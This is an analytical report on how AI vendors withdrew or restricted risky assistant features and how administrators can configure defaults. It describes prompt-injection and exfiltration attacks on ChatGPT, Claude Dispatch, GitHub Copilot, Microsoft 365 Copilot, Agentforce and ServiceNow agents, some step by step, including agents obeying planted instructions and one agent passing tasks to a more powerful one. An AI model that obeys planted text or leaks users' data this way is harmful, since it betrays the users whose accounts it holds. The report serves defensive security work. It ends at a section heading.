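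The numbers are consistent with OpenAI's explanation. Techopedia counted slightly more than 1,000 plugins in the plugin store, against more than 3 million custom GPTs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a GPT can consist of only written instructions, but they do show that builders had moved to GPTs. In Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers By Phasing Out Plugins*, a journalist suggested that OpenAI might have favoured GPTs, with their more limited functions, partly to deal with security concerns about plugins. That is possible but speculative.

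Whatever the motive, closing plugins had some security benefit. It removed every vulnerable plugin at once, including those whose developers Rehberger could not reach. GPTs also moved the choice of tools from the user to the builder. Any plugin user could pair a web reader with a mail tool without considering how text on a web page might make the model misuse them, whereas a careful GPT builder could avoid such pairings. But the design did not require builders to be careful, and a GPT that could both read the web and act in a user's account still exposed a model with the user's authority to text written by strangers.

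### How third-party actions came back as plugins

The capability has since changed names. Drag's *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* traces it from plugins to GPTs, to the connectors that OpenAI launched in 2025, to "apps" and finally to "plugins again". In 2025 OpenAI also adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to outside tools.

Zapier also replaced its old plugin. An intermediate product, AI Actions, has since been discontinued, and Zapier's help page about the end of the plugin now recommends Zapier MCP. Zapier says this can connect an assistant to more than 9,000 apps and 40,000 actions, including sending messages and updating records. Someone who lost the mail plugin in 2024 can therefore give an assistant the same access today, and much more.

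OpenAI has changed what it tells developers. In 2023 it wrote of plugins performing "safe, constrained actions". *Security & Privacy*, part of its 2026 documentation for the new plugins, says that the plugins' tools can access user data and perform write actions, and tells developers to "assume prompt injection and malicious inputs will reach your server". It advises them to request as few permissions as possible, check every input even if the model supplied it, and require human confirmation for anything irreversible.

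Two details of the newer design are relevant to Rehberger's attacks. ChatGPT itself can now ask users to confirm destructive actions, so developers don't have to build their own confirmation prompts as Zapier did. This is part of what Rehberger had asked for in 2023, though users may not read such prompts. OpenAI also runs the visible part of a plugin in an isolated frame with strict limits on what it can contact. The only such limits on the developer's own server are those set by its host, so once ChatGPT has sent private data there, OpenAI's software no longer controls where it goes.

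The plugins of 2026 are probably harder to abuse than those of 2023, because the models resist injection better and confirmation prompts are built in. The 2024 closure contributed little to this improvement. A user who links a mailbox and lets ChatGPT read the web recreates the conditions of the Zapier attack and depends on the newer protections to stop it.

### Atlas closed, but its agent moved

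OpenAI announced in July 2026 that Atlas would stop working on 9 August, less than ten months after its launch. OpenAI's notice to users, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, says the company was moving the browser's agent into ChatGPT and Codex to support "a more capable browser experience". The notice mentions security only as a reason for users to leave promptly, since a discontinued browser may stop receiving updates.

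Reporters described the closure in similar terms. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, called it a reshuffle more than a retreat, part of a plan to merge ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas into one desktop program. Zahn (2026), in *ChatGPT Atlas ends on August 9*, observed that OpenAI was replacing everything it cut and guessed that a separate browser had been the more expensive option.

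The replacements can do at least as much as Atlas could. 9to5Mac reported that the desktop app has a built-in browser that can log in to websites, fill in forms, manage passwords and stay signed in between sessions. Agents can also finish tasks in a second browser that runs on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI recommends its Chrome extension for tasks that need a person's existing accounts and open tabs.

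All three conditions for data theft are therefore still present, and some people may now be more exposed. Someone who tried Atlas as a second browser and signed in to few accounts there may now run the agent in the Chrome profile where they are signed in to their bank, email and work accounts. The remote browser could reduce the risk to files on the user's computer, because the agent runs on OpenAI's servers, but the agent can still misuse any account the user signs in to there.

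Zenity's hijackings of Atlas were still unpatched in August and ended when the product shut down. The closure doesn't show whether the same techniques work on Atlas's successors. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9* therefore advised companies to treat the move as a reason for a new security review and to limit the agent to the accounts and pages each task requires. It cited research in which malicious pages had tricked browser agents into revealing login details.

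Users mostly lost convenience. Their bookmarks, open tabs and history did not transfer automatically. After the closure, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* told people who had not exported their data to contact support, but did not guarantee recovery. Attackers now have a new program to study in place of Atlas.

### Claude Dispatch and the flaw that outlived its deadline

Dispatch lets people send work from a phone to Claude Desktop, the version of Anthropic's assistant that runs on their computer and can use its files and programs. Anthropic released Dispatch on 17 March 2026 to subscribers on two of its individual plans, according to its *Release notes*. Users liked being able to make changes on their home computer by sending a short message while they were out, but this ability also made Dispatch risky.

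The security researcher Gal Weizman found that Dispatch also accepted messages from an ordinary logged-in session on Claude's website. A malicious browser extension with permission to control that site could therefore give orders to the agent on the computer. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* describes a demonstration in which an extension sent four prepared messages and automatically clicked the "Allow" buttons. When Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar software package, the extension sent reassurance in the user's name, and Claude installed it. The package only opened the calculator, but it could have run other code. The extension could be on a different computer from the one under attack, as long as both were signed in to the same Claude account.

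This attack is related to prompt injection but isn't an example of it in the usual sense. The extension wrote directly in the user's message box rather than planting text in a document for Claude to find, so even a model with perfect resistance to planted text could have obeyed. The extension also approved its own requests. Rehberger had warned of a similar weakness in 2023, when explaining why Zapier's confirmation had to be authenticated.

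Weizman's company, Forever, reported the flaw on 14 May 2026. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. By the time Weizman published on 4 November, Anthropic had closed Dispatch to new users, but it was still running and, by Weizman's account, still exploitable. Anthropic's help page, *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, told existing users that they could keep using Dispatch "for now" and directed others to Cowork in the cloud. The page warned that malicious content could trigger actions that are hard to undo, but gave no security reason for the retirement.

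On 30 November, Anthropic emailed users that it would switch Dispatch off in stages from 7 December, and announced a replacement (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Anthropic tue Claude Dispatch, son agent piloté depuis le smartphone*). If the company keeps to that date, the shutdown will begin almost seven months after the report. A plan to retire a product does not protect the people still using it, and it can weaken the case for repairing the product in the meantime.

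Anthropic told Weizman's team about the retirement when it replied to their report, so the flaw may well have influenced the decision. Anthropic also had a business reason to retire the feature. It brought Cowork to the web and to phones in July and began adding it to every Claude conversation in September, which left less need for a separate way to send tasks from a phone. It is unclear from the available evidence which reason mattered more.

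Users who switch to the cloud version avoid part of the risk. Their tasks run on Anthropic's servers, so a hijacked session has no direct path to the files on their computer. They lose the ability to use local files and programs from a phone, which was the main attraction of Dispatch. But Weizman says the same design remains in two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions, which still let the web direct an agent on a user's computer and permit the same attack. Forever sells security products and benefits if the problem is seen as broad, but its claim is specific enough for others to test.

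Anthropic has offered one partial safeguard. Since June, administrators on its Team and Enterprise plans can require members to verify a device before it can control a local Claude Code session remotely. The requirement would not cover Weizman's most serious case, in which an employee signs in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop, because the employer's settings do not apply to that account.

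### GitHub removes images from Copilot Chat

The benefits of withdrawing a feature are clearer in smaller cases. Many chat assistants display images in their answers, and an image's web address can leak private data. Willison has listed this weakness in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q and several other products.

Vendors first tried to keep showing images while stopping them from leaking data. In December 2023 OpenAI made ChatGPT check whether an image was "safe" before showing it. Willison (2023) called this fix "half-baked", because the iPhone app did not yet have the check and a creative attacker might disguise the data well enough to pass it. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot Chat, could also leak data through images in the VS Code editor, so in 2024 GitHub blocked images from untrusted domains.

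A similar rule on GitHub's website let Copilot Chat load images only from GitHub's domains. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a way around it that a researcher found in June 2025. To show outside images safely, GitHub fetches them through a relay called Camo and gives each one a signed address. An attacker cannot forge the signature, so a hijacked Copilot cannot make up a new address containing stolen text. The researcher instead collected valid signed addresses beforehand, one for every letter and symbol, each leading to an invisible one-pixel image on the researcher's server.

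The rest of the attack took one hidden comment in a pull request, which is a proposed change to somebody's code. When a developer asked Copilot about the pull request, Copilot followed the comment's instructions to play a small game and "draw" private text as a row of these images. The browser loaded the images in order, so the researcher's server could read the text letter by letter. In tests, the attack revealed the description of an undisclosed security flaw in a private project, and it could search a victim's code for access keys to Amazon's cloud service.

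GitHub fixed the problem on 14 August 2025 by turning off images in Copilot Chat entirely. It also blocked the use of Camo to leak users' content, according to Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration*. Developers could no longer see images in the assistant's answers, but the change also closed a channel that attackers had been able to use without a click from the victim.

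Removing images did not fix the injection itself. Earlier in the same work, the researcher had made Copilot recommend a malicious package and put private code into an ordinary link, which would leak the code if the developer clicked it. The removal stops neither attack. It is still a solid gain against theft, because an attacker who could once collect data silently must now persuade somebody to click.

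### Microsoft removes live links from Copilot's diagrams

Attackers can be good at getting users to click a malicious link, as a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed. Copilot works with an organisation's mail and documents, and it can draw diagrams from a text notation called Mermaid. The researcher Adam Logue hid instructions in an Excel file. According to daily.dev's *Microsoft 365 Copilot arbitrary data exfiltration via Mermaid diagrams*, when a user asked for a summary, Copilot fetched the user's recent emails, encoded them and put them in the link behind a fake login button, which it drew as a diagram. The user appeared to need to log in to read a sensitive document, but clicking the button sent the emails to Logue's server.

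Red Hot Cyber reported that Microsoft had trouble reproducing the attack at first but had removed interactive links from the diagrams by September 2025 to fix the flaw. Users can still ask for a diagram but can't click through to another page. CyberMaterial wrote in *Copilot flaw exposes sensitive data* that the change effectively closed the channel used in the attack. That is accurate if it is taken to cover only that channel.

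Researchers soon described other ways to get data out of the same product. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a chain of Copilot flaws that Rehberger presented at the DEF CON security conference, including a leak through Copilot's preview of web page code (HTML). SearchLeak followed in June 2026 and could let an attacker steal emails and authentication codes, according to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026).

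SearchLeak began with a link to Microsoft's genuine Copilot search page, with the attacker's instructions inside the address. When the victim clicked, Copilot looked up an email and wrote its title into the address of an image. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the browser would not load an image directly from the attacker's server, but it was allowed to contact Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing fetched the image for the browser and so passed the email's title to the attacker. As with Cowork's list of permitted domains, the data left through an approved destination.

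Microsoft also patched SearchLeak. Its earlier removal of diagram links had worked to the extent that none of these later attacks needed a diagram. But Copilot can display so many kinds of content that customers can infer little about the security of the others from a fix to one. To cut the risk of theft substantially, Microsoft would have to restrict outside requests for all of them, which would also remove more features people use.

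The features' commercial value probably explains much of the contrast with plugins, Atlas and Dispatch. Hardly anyone chooses a coding assistant for its pictures or an office assistant for clickable diagrams, so GitHub and Microsoft could give these up for good. The larger products were built mainly to act in other services, so their vendors had a strong commercial reason to bring that capability back.

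### ChatGPT agent launches without memory

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 without memory, the feature that lets ordinary ChatGPT remember details about its users between conversations. The agent could browse the web, run code and read from connected services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company disabled memory at launch because an injection might try to steal what was stored there. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that testers had demonstrated attacks that leaked such data little by little.

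OpenAI's test results help explain the caution. The table compares how often the model and two versions of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent, ignored planted instructions in a visual browser.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Attempts to steal data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
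| Attempts to make the agent fetch private data and send it out | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The new agent was better than both predecessors at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but worse than the o3 version at resisting theft. It failed the hardest test a third of the time, and it had more tools than Operator. These figures are for the model alone, without the monitors, confirmation requests and network limits that OpenAI added, so the finished product should have done better.

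Leaving out memory affects a different step of the attack from the changes at GitHub and Microsoft. It gives a hijacked agent less to steal, but closes no outbound channel. This is useful because memory is otherwise available in every task. A person who asks an agent to compare hotels might never connect a mailbox or sign in to anything, but with memory on, the agent could still have details about that person's health or employer when it opens a hostile page.

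As a result, users had to repeat preferences that ChatGPT had already stored. The agent could still read anything in the current conversation, connected services and accounts the user had signed in to. OpenAI itself lists connectors and logged-in sites as places an injection could take data from.

OpenAI said it might revisit the decision, and it left memory on in ordinary ChatGPT, which also reads web pages and files from strangers. In *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* (Embrace The Red, 2025), Rehberger showed that an attacker who wrote a web page or PDF could steal the past chat history of a user who asked ChatGPT to process it. ChatGPT had already added that history to the model's input before the user typed anything.

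## What can administrators switch off, and what arrives switched on?

On business plans, administrators can switch off many features for their own staff, so a company doesn't have to wait for its vendor to withdraw a risky one. On the larger plans, they can do this group by group. Until an administrator changes them, the vendor's default settings apply. These differ between vendors, between plans from the same vendor and sometimes from one month to the next.

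### The controls

The simplest control is an organisation-wide switch. An owner of a Claude Team or Enterprise account can turn off Claude in Chrome for every member, and planted text cannot turn it back on. Everyone then loses the feature, including people who used it only on harmless sites.

With role-based controls, an administrator can give a connector to the sales team, for example, and withhold it from payroll. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu offer these controls, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. On ChatGPT Business, an administrator can only enable or disable a connector for the whole workspace.

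Organisations can also choose which connectors to make available. In a training course for administrators, Anthropic describes three "gates" between a connector and an employee: an owner must add the connector, the employee's role must include it, and the employee must link an account. Claude then has the same access as the employee in the connected service. With a custom connector that uses a shared login, however, Claude has that login's access, whichever employee is using it.

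Administrators can let a connector read data without letting it write. Anthropic lets owners set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and members can't override the setting. Anthropic gives the example of an assistant that may search and summarise email but not send any. OpenAI has similar switches, plus one for actions that a developer adds to a connector later. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), if an administrator allows both reading and writing, all future actions are approved automatically by default.

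Large customers of OpenAI can also limit what the model may enter into a tool. For instance, they can let it send email only to addresses at their company's domain, or search only messages from approved senders. These restrictions are deterministic, and they interrupt the attack at the points where software limits were most effective in the earlier experiments.

Administrators can restrict browser agents with a list of permitted or forbidden sites. Anthropic recommends starting Claude in Chrome with a short list of permitted sites and expanding it over time. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes separate rules for visiting a site, uploading files to it and downloading from it. A company could let the agent read a supplier's website but block file uploads to it, although the agent might still be able to type confidential text into a form.

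Logs don't prevent attacks, but they can show which files a hijacked agent opened and whom the company needs to notify. OpenAI provides its compliance records only to eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces, so a Business customer may have to reconstruct an incident from the connected services' records.

### Where one switch doesn't reach

These settings can cover less than their names suggest. Claude Cowork follows an organisation's list of permitted network destinations, but Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that the list doesn't apply to web search, web fetching, connectors or Claude in Chrome. An administrator who restricts only the network therefore leaves several outbound channels open, each of which has its own setting elsewhere.

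OpenAI's approval settings have a similar gap. They govern ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but a "workspace agent" that an employee builds for colleagues follows approval rules set by its builder. The order of OpenAI's browser policies also matters. The system reads them from top to bottom, and an administrator can set a policy to stop the system from reading further when that policy matches. If a permissive policy for one team had this setting and sat above the company's baseline restrictions, the system would skip those restrictions for that team.

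New features can also reach users without a new decision by an administrator. *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide from Harmonic Security, which sells AI security products, warns that a role set to "All capabilities" automatically gains each capability Anthropic adds. Harmonic also found Dispatch running on a Team plan on 10 September 2026, although Anthropic's documentation limited it to individual plans. The flaw Weizman had reported in May was still unfixed at that time, and Harmonic found no documented switch that an administrator who had read about the risk could have used to turn Dispatch off.

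### What starts on

The table below covers connectors, web access, write actions and browser agents. It draws on the pages above, OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise*, Anthropic's *Set up browser use in Claude Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans* and a Microsoft 365 practitioner's guide, Topedia's *How to disable all Federated Copilot Connectors by default* (2026). Many vendor help pages don't show when they were updated, so the last column gives a date only where one is known.

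| Product | Capability | How it starts | Who can change it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Connectors | A selected set on in new workspaces; later additions generally off | Workspace administrators | OpenAI, undated |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Actions in Google Docs, Sheets and Slides | Off | Workspace administrators | OpenAI, undated |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Scheduled tasks that an event can trigger | Off | Owners and administrators | OpenAI, undated |
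| ChatGPT Business | Connectors | On | Administrators, for everyone at once | OpenAI, undated |
| ChatGPT Business | Actions in Google Docs, Sheets and Slides | On | Workspace administrators | OpenAI, undated |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft's connectors to outside services | On | AI Administrator or Global Administrator | Microsoft, undated; Topedia, May 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Agents built on MCP | On | Administrators | Microsoft, October 2025 |
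| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Web search | On | IT administrators, then each user | Microsoft, 2024 |
| Claude Team and Enterprise | Connectors | Off until an owner adds one | Owners; members then link their accounts | Anthropic, undated |
| Claude Team and Enterprise | Web search | Off until an owner enables it | Owners | Anthropic, undated |
| Claude Team and Enterprise | Cowork writing through connectors without approval for each task | Off | Owners | Anthropic, undated |
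| Claude Team | Claude in Chrome and Cowork's built-in browser | On | Owners | Anthropic, October 2026 |
| Claude Enterprise | Claude in Chrome and Cowork's built-in browser | On, unless an owner had turned them off | Owners | Anthropic, October 2026 |

No vendor sets cautious defaults for every feature. Anthropic requires an owner to add each connector, but its browser agent is on by default for the same customers, except in organisations that have enabled its settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. In OpenAI's browser agent, a setting that no policy covers uses "the product default", so an administrator who wants certainty has to set a value explicitly.

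OpenAI's default approval setting is "Allow low-risk actions", which lets ChatGPT carry out actions it classifies as low-risk without asking. Administrators can choose a stricter setting, up to a prompt before every read and every change. The June whitepaper promised confirmation before any external write, so customers who rely on that promise have reason to check their current setting.

OpenAI gives its smaller customers looser defaults. Connectors are on by default in Business workspaces, while most new connectors are off by default for Enterprise. Before Atlas closed, Business customers also got the browser automatically, while Enterprise customers had to opt in. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* told customers not to use the browser with confidential or production data, and acknowledged that it produced no compliance logs and had no lists of permitted or blocked sites. Small companies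 may value a product that works without configuration, but they are also the least likely to employ someone who would read that page.

Defaults can change after a customer has checked them. In an earlier version of its help page for Claude in Chrome, Anthropic told Enterprise customers that the extension and the browser built into Claude Desktop were both off by default. By 5 October 2026, both were on by default. Anthropic preserved the choice of any owner who had already turned the features off, but owners who had relied on the old default had made no such choice.

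In April, administrators had seven days to adjust the settings for Microsoft's connectors to services such as Notion, HubSpot and Google Calendar before the connectors reached users, according to Topedia's *Federated Copilot Connectors will reach General Availability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). The connectors were already on in Researcher, Copilot's research agent. An administrator can now disable them all with a short script, which takes effect for users within a few hours. A week is enough time to run it if the administrator knows the connectors are coming and doesn't first have to consult a legal or security team.

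OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) show how often administrators may need to review their settings. In September and October alone, OpenAI added role-based access to plugins, new limits on which documents connectors can read, and permissions for websites that employees build in ChatGPT. Several of the riskier additions were off by default, including public publishing of those websites and their access to connected accounts. On 17 September, OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT for Word would be on by default from 1 October.

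### Changing the product or documenting the setting

When researchers show that a default setting is exploitable, a vendor can change it for everyone or tell customers how to change it themselves. Two cases from late 2025 show the difference.

Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform for AI agents that work with a company's customer records. The security firm Noma found an attack on Agentforce, which it called ForcedLeak, that used the forms businesses put on their websites for potential customers. Noma submitted an enquiry with instructions in the form's description field, which accepted up to 42,000 characters. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent followed the instructions, collected customer data and put it in the address of an image.

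Salesforce already allowed the image to load only from a list of trusted domains, but the registration for one of them had expired, and Noma bought it for about five dollars. As with Cowork's list of permitted domains, the restriction worked as written and still let the data through.

Noma reported the problem in July 2025. Salesforce recovered the domain, and on 8 September it began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for Agentforce and its Einstein AI products, which stopped agents from sending output to any address outside the list. Customers got this protection even if they had never heard of the attack, but those whose agents used other outside addresses had to add them to the list. The planted text can still reach the agent and distort its answers, and the protection lasts only while somebody keeps expired domains off the list.

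ServiceNow, which makes software for managing IT requests and other internal company work, responded differently. In November 2025 the security firm AppOmni described an attack on its Now Assist agents. An outsider or junior employee writes instructions in a record, such as a support ticket, and a harmless agent reads them while working for someone else. The harmless agent then passes tasks it can't do itself, such as copying a restricted record or sending an email, to a more powerful agent. That agent works with the permissions of the employee who started the original task, who may be an administrator.

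The attack depended on ServiceNow's default settings, which customers could change. These settings put agents in the same team and made them discoverable to one another. AppOmni found that the attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection turned on. ServiceNow told the researchers that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. AppOmni advised customers to require supervision for powerful agents, put agents with different duties in separate teams and monitor what agents do.

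ServiceNow had an argument for leaving the default settings alone. Agents that call one another are part of what it sells, it can't tell which of a customer's combinations are safe, and changing the default could have broken workflows that companies depended on. But it could have separated the agents only in new installations, which had no workflows to break. Documentation helps administrators who read it and have time to reorganise the agents. For everyone else, the exposure is unchanged and responsibility for it is now easier to assign to the customer, so the documentation is mostly risk transfer in the terms used here.

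The two flaws aren't exactly equivalent, because Salesforce could close its outbound channel without removing the agent's main function, while ServiceNow's exposure came from a function it wanted to keep. As with GitHub's images and OpenAI's plugins, the vendor made the firmer change where it had less to give up.

### Should a company of 5,000 connect its mail?

Suppose a company already uses an AI assistant, and staff want it to work with their email. The administrator can leave the email connector off, allow it to read messages, or allow it to read and send them.

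| Setting | What a planted email could reach | What staff lose | What the administrator must find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing through the connector | Search, summaries and replies based on their mail | Whether a browser agent can open webmail instead |
| Read only | The mailbox of the employee whose assistant reads it, but the data needs another way out | Sending and filing; they must copy drafts across by hand | Which web tools and other connectors the same employees have |
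| Read and write | The same mailbox, with email itself as the way out, and the power to write in the employee's name | Little | Who needs to send, to whom, and whether a person approves each message |

This example uses invented numbers to compare the options. An attacker sends one poisoned email to all 5,000 employees. That day, 10% of them ask the assistant to go through their inbox, and the model follows the planted instructions in 1% of those sessions. The attacker hijacks five assistants (5,000 × 10% × 1%).

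With the connector off, the number is zero unless staff give the assistant their mail another way. They could do so through Claude in Chrome, which is on by default for Team customers and works in a browser where the employee may be signed in to webmail. An administrator who turns off the mail connector but overlooks the browser agent leaves on a tool that lacks the connector's read and write settings. Staff can also paste messages into a chat, but that exposes only what they paste.

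Under the read-only setting, the attacker still has five hijacked assistants, each able to search one employee's mail. If those employees also have live web access or a connector that can write somewhere an outsider can see, all five mailboxes are at risk. Otherwise, the attacker can only distort the assistants' answers, perhaps by making a summary show the wrong bank details for a supplier. The safety of read-only mail access therefore depends on which other tools the assistant has, which is also why OpenAI's tiers for Lockdown Mode rank reading from a trusted connector as a medium risk.

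Administrators can also set ChatGPT Enterprise to exclude Outlook messages that carry particular sensitivity labels, the tags companies use to mark confidential material. This works only if staff label their mail. It also doesn't check labels on attachments, so a spreadsheet labelled confidential would get through if the message itself had no label.

With full access, all five hijackings could lead to theft without any other tool. Full access also allows attacks like the resignation letter, in which a message goes to the wrong person but nothing leaves the company. Most employees probably don't need an assistant that can send email. If only 200 do, and the administrator gives only them that permission, the expected number of hijacked assistants that can send email falls from 5 to 0.2. Restricting recipients to the company's domain would also stop direct theft by email from those 200, although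 the administrator would need to check that the rule covers copied recipients and mailing lists with outside members. The rule would still allow a false payment request from one colleague to another.

This company could reasonably give most staff read-only access, withhold live web tools and browser agents from them where their work allows, and let the 200 send to colleagues. Anthropic's course similarly advises starting with read-only access and permitting writing once a team has shown that it needs it and the person responsible for data risk has agreed. It also notes that withdrawing access later breaks the workflows people have built, so a company that starts with broad access will find it harder to restrict it.

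The arrangement suits a company on a plan with roles. On ChatGPT Business, the administrator would have to give all 5,000 employees the same connector, exposing everyone to the risk because 200 of them need to send email. The arrangement also doesn't help a company whose staff must combine email with live web research. That company would have to either give up that work or rely on the model to resist injection.

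### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised security chiefs to block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future. Its note, *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, argued that the browsers' default settings put user experience ahead of security. It also warned that the browsers could send the contents of open tabs to an AI company's servers, and that planted instructions could make their agents act against the user.

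There was good evidence at the time for blocking these tools. Zenity Labs reported in *Claude in Chrome* that the extension always ran with the user's logins and offered no way to switch them off. It could also read a page's network requests and run code in the page, which would give a hijacked agent more access than an ordinary visitor has. Atlas was on by default for Business customers but didn't provide logs or site lists. If a company can neither restrict a tool nor see what it did, blocking is the only control left. The University of Washington team's tests a few weeks later supported the same conclusion for several products.

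One objection is that companies can no longer easily block "AI browsers". In 2025 an IT department could stop people from installing Atlas or Comet. By late 2026 OpenAI's agent was in ChatGPT's desktop app and a Chrome extension, Anthropic's was in Claude Desktop, and Google and Microsoft had put theirs in Chrome and Edge. A company that follows Gartner's advice now has to find a setting in each of these products and recheck it when the defaults change.

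Another objection is that a blanket ban ignores how the products now differ. Cowork's built-in browser can't use the user's existing logins unless the user imports them. An employee could let it compare public prices on three approved websites without exposing any private account, so blocking that task prevents very little harm. The same browser with imported logins and no list of approved sites is close to what Gartner was worried about.

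Microsoft's guidance for organisations introducing Copilot recommends keeping web search on by default and limiting it by group, which it describes as the policy that "maximizes value". Web search is a narrower capability than a browser agent, and restricting it by group is sensible. But Microsoft has a commercial interest in customers using its product, so it has less reason than Gartner to recommend leaving a feature off.

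Gartner's advice to ban these tools was sound for companies that had no controls over them. A company that now has site lists, logs and separate logins would do better to block browser agents by default and permit them for particular groups and sites. This preserves more useful work but requires an administrator who can maintain the lists. A company without such an administrator is still better off with the ban.

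### When staff use their own accounts

The most practical objection to any ban is that employees may get around it. Someone who can't connect work email to the company's assistant can connect it to a personal account instead. Security staff call this use of unapproved AI tools "shadow AI". The attack works just as well on the personal account, but the company no longer controls the settings or has the logs. A ban therefore reduces risk only to the extent that people stop doing the task or find a safer way.

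Vendors also let companies restrict which accounts employees use. In ChatGPT Enterprise, owners can stop members from switching between a work and a personal account in the same app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* lists a network control, Workspace Blocking, that limits people to the workspaces their employer allows. Companies can also use a Chrome policy to restrict the Claude extension to their own organisation. These controls depend on the company managing the device, browser or network, so they do little to limit what employees use on their own phones.

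A more direct control is to prevent employees from connecting their work accounts to personal AI accounts. If a company has verified its domain and asked OpenAI to enable the restriction, ChatGPT blocks connections between mailboxes at that domain and personal ChatGPT accounts on any device. Anthropic offers Enterprise customers a similar restriction. This protects the data better than banning personal accounts, because the company doesn't have to find those accounts.

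It doesn't stop Alice from pasting an email into her personal chat or uploading a downloaded file. OpenAI's version covers a fixed list of services, including Gmail, Outlook, Slack and SharePoint, and customers have to request it from support. It also applies only to new connections, so if Alice linked her work mailbox to her personal account last spring, that link keeps working until somebody disconnects it.

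## How much does the default setting change the outcome?

Most people never change a setting, so the default can determine whether a protection covers almost everybody or almost nobody. Microsoft has measured this with multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, as well as a password. In a 2023 post, Microsoft reported that only 0.7% of monthly users of its business accounts had it in 2017. The company made it free for every customer in 2018, and a year later 1.8% of users had it.

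In 2019 Microsoft began turning on multifactor authentication for new customer organisations, in a package called "security defaults", and more than 80% of them left the package on. The share of users with multifactor authentication rose to more than 25%, partly because the pandemic changed how people worked, and reached just over 37% by 2023.

### Who is still exposed

Users who never change the setting are exposed if a protection is off by default, whereas only those who turn it off are exposed if it is on by default. The table compares the two defaults for a million users, assuming the protection always works. The numbers are invented, but the shares of users who change the setting are in the same range as Microsoft's.

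| | Protection starts off | Protection starts on |
|---|---|---|
| Who changes the setting | 2% turn it on | 10% turn it off |
| People exposed | 980,000 | 100,000 |
| Attacks stopped, if everyone faces equal risk | 2% | 90% |
| Attacks stopped, if risk differs as described below | 1% | 69% |

The last row accounts for people who change settings being atypical. People who turn a protection on are often careful already, so the example assumes that they encounter half as many attacks as other people. It assumes four times as many for those who turn the protection off, because they usually need whatever it blocks. Under these assumptions, a protection that is on by default stops fewer attacks than its 90% coverage suggests, but still far more than one that is off by default.

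The organisations most at risk may also be the least likely to change a default setting, because nobody there would read advice to turn on a protection. Weinert (2022), then Microsoft's director of identity security, pointed out in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* that many companies have no security experts, and often no IT team at all, and said these organisations often had the most compromised accounts.

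### AutoRun: the same update, first optional and then automatic

Older versions of Windows had a feature called AutoRun that could start a program from a USB drive as soon as someone plugged it in. Worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, used AutoRun to spread. Microsoft restricted the feature in Windows 7 and in November 2009 offered the same change to users of older versions, who had to find and download it themselves. In February 2011 the company added that update to Windows Update (Shostack, 2011, *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update*). The update itself was the same, so the case comes close to a test of the default alone.

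Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reports that by May 2011, the company's malware removal tool was finding 59% fewer infections by AutoRun-abusing malware per scanned computer on Windows XP than in 2010, and 74% fewer on Vista. The 82% drop in Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) is for one version of Vista and is measured from January 2011. XP infections fell by 62% from the same starting point.

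These are before-and-after comparisons without a control group. Shostack, who worked on the problem at Microsoft, warned that nobody could count the infections AutoRun had caused, because most of the malware had other ways to spread. Those other ways also kept infections from falling to zero, as Help Net Security's *Huge decline of Autorun-abusing malware* reported. The Register (2011) put the remaining infections at a little over 400,000 in May.

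There were also fewer attempted infections on computers that already had Microsoft's antivirus protection. Microsoft attributed this to fewer infected machines trying to spread the worms. The attempts dropped immediately after the update, which favours that explanation over a general decline in the worms for some other reason. If Microsoft is right, the new default helped even people who didn't need it. AI vendors can't count on the same benefit, because a planted web page doesn't usually turn its victims into new sources of attack.

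Later USB worms relied more on persuading users. Microsoft's *Raspberry Robin worm part of larger ecosystem facilitating pre-ransomware activity* (2022) describes drives containing a shortcut file disguised as a folder, which infected the computer when the user clicked it. Within 30 days, nearly 3,000 devices in almost 1,000 organisations had raised alerts connected with the worm. Some of the earlier drives still used AutoRun. Windows had it off by default, but many organisations had switched it back on through old company-wide policies. Microsoft's *Crypto clipper uses Tor worm like propagation for persistence control* (2026) describes a worm that has spread through malicious shortcuts since February 2026.

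### Office macros: already off, but one click from on

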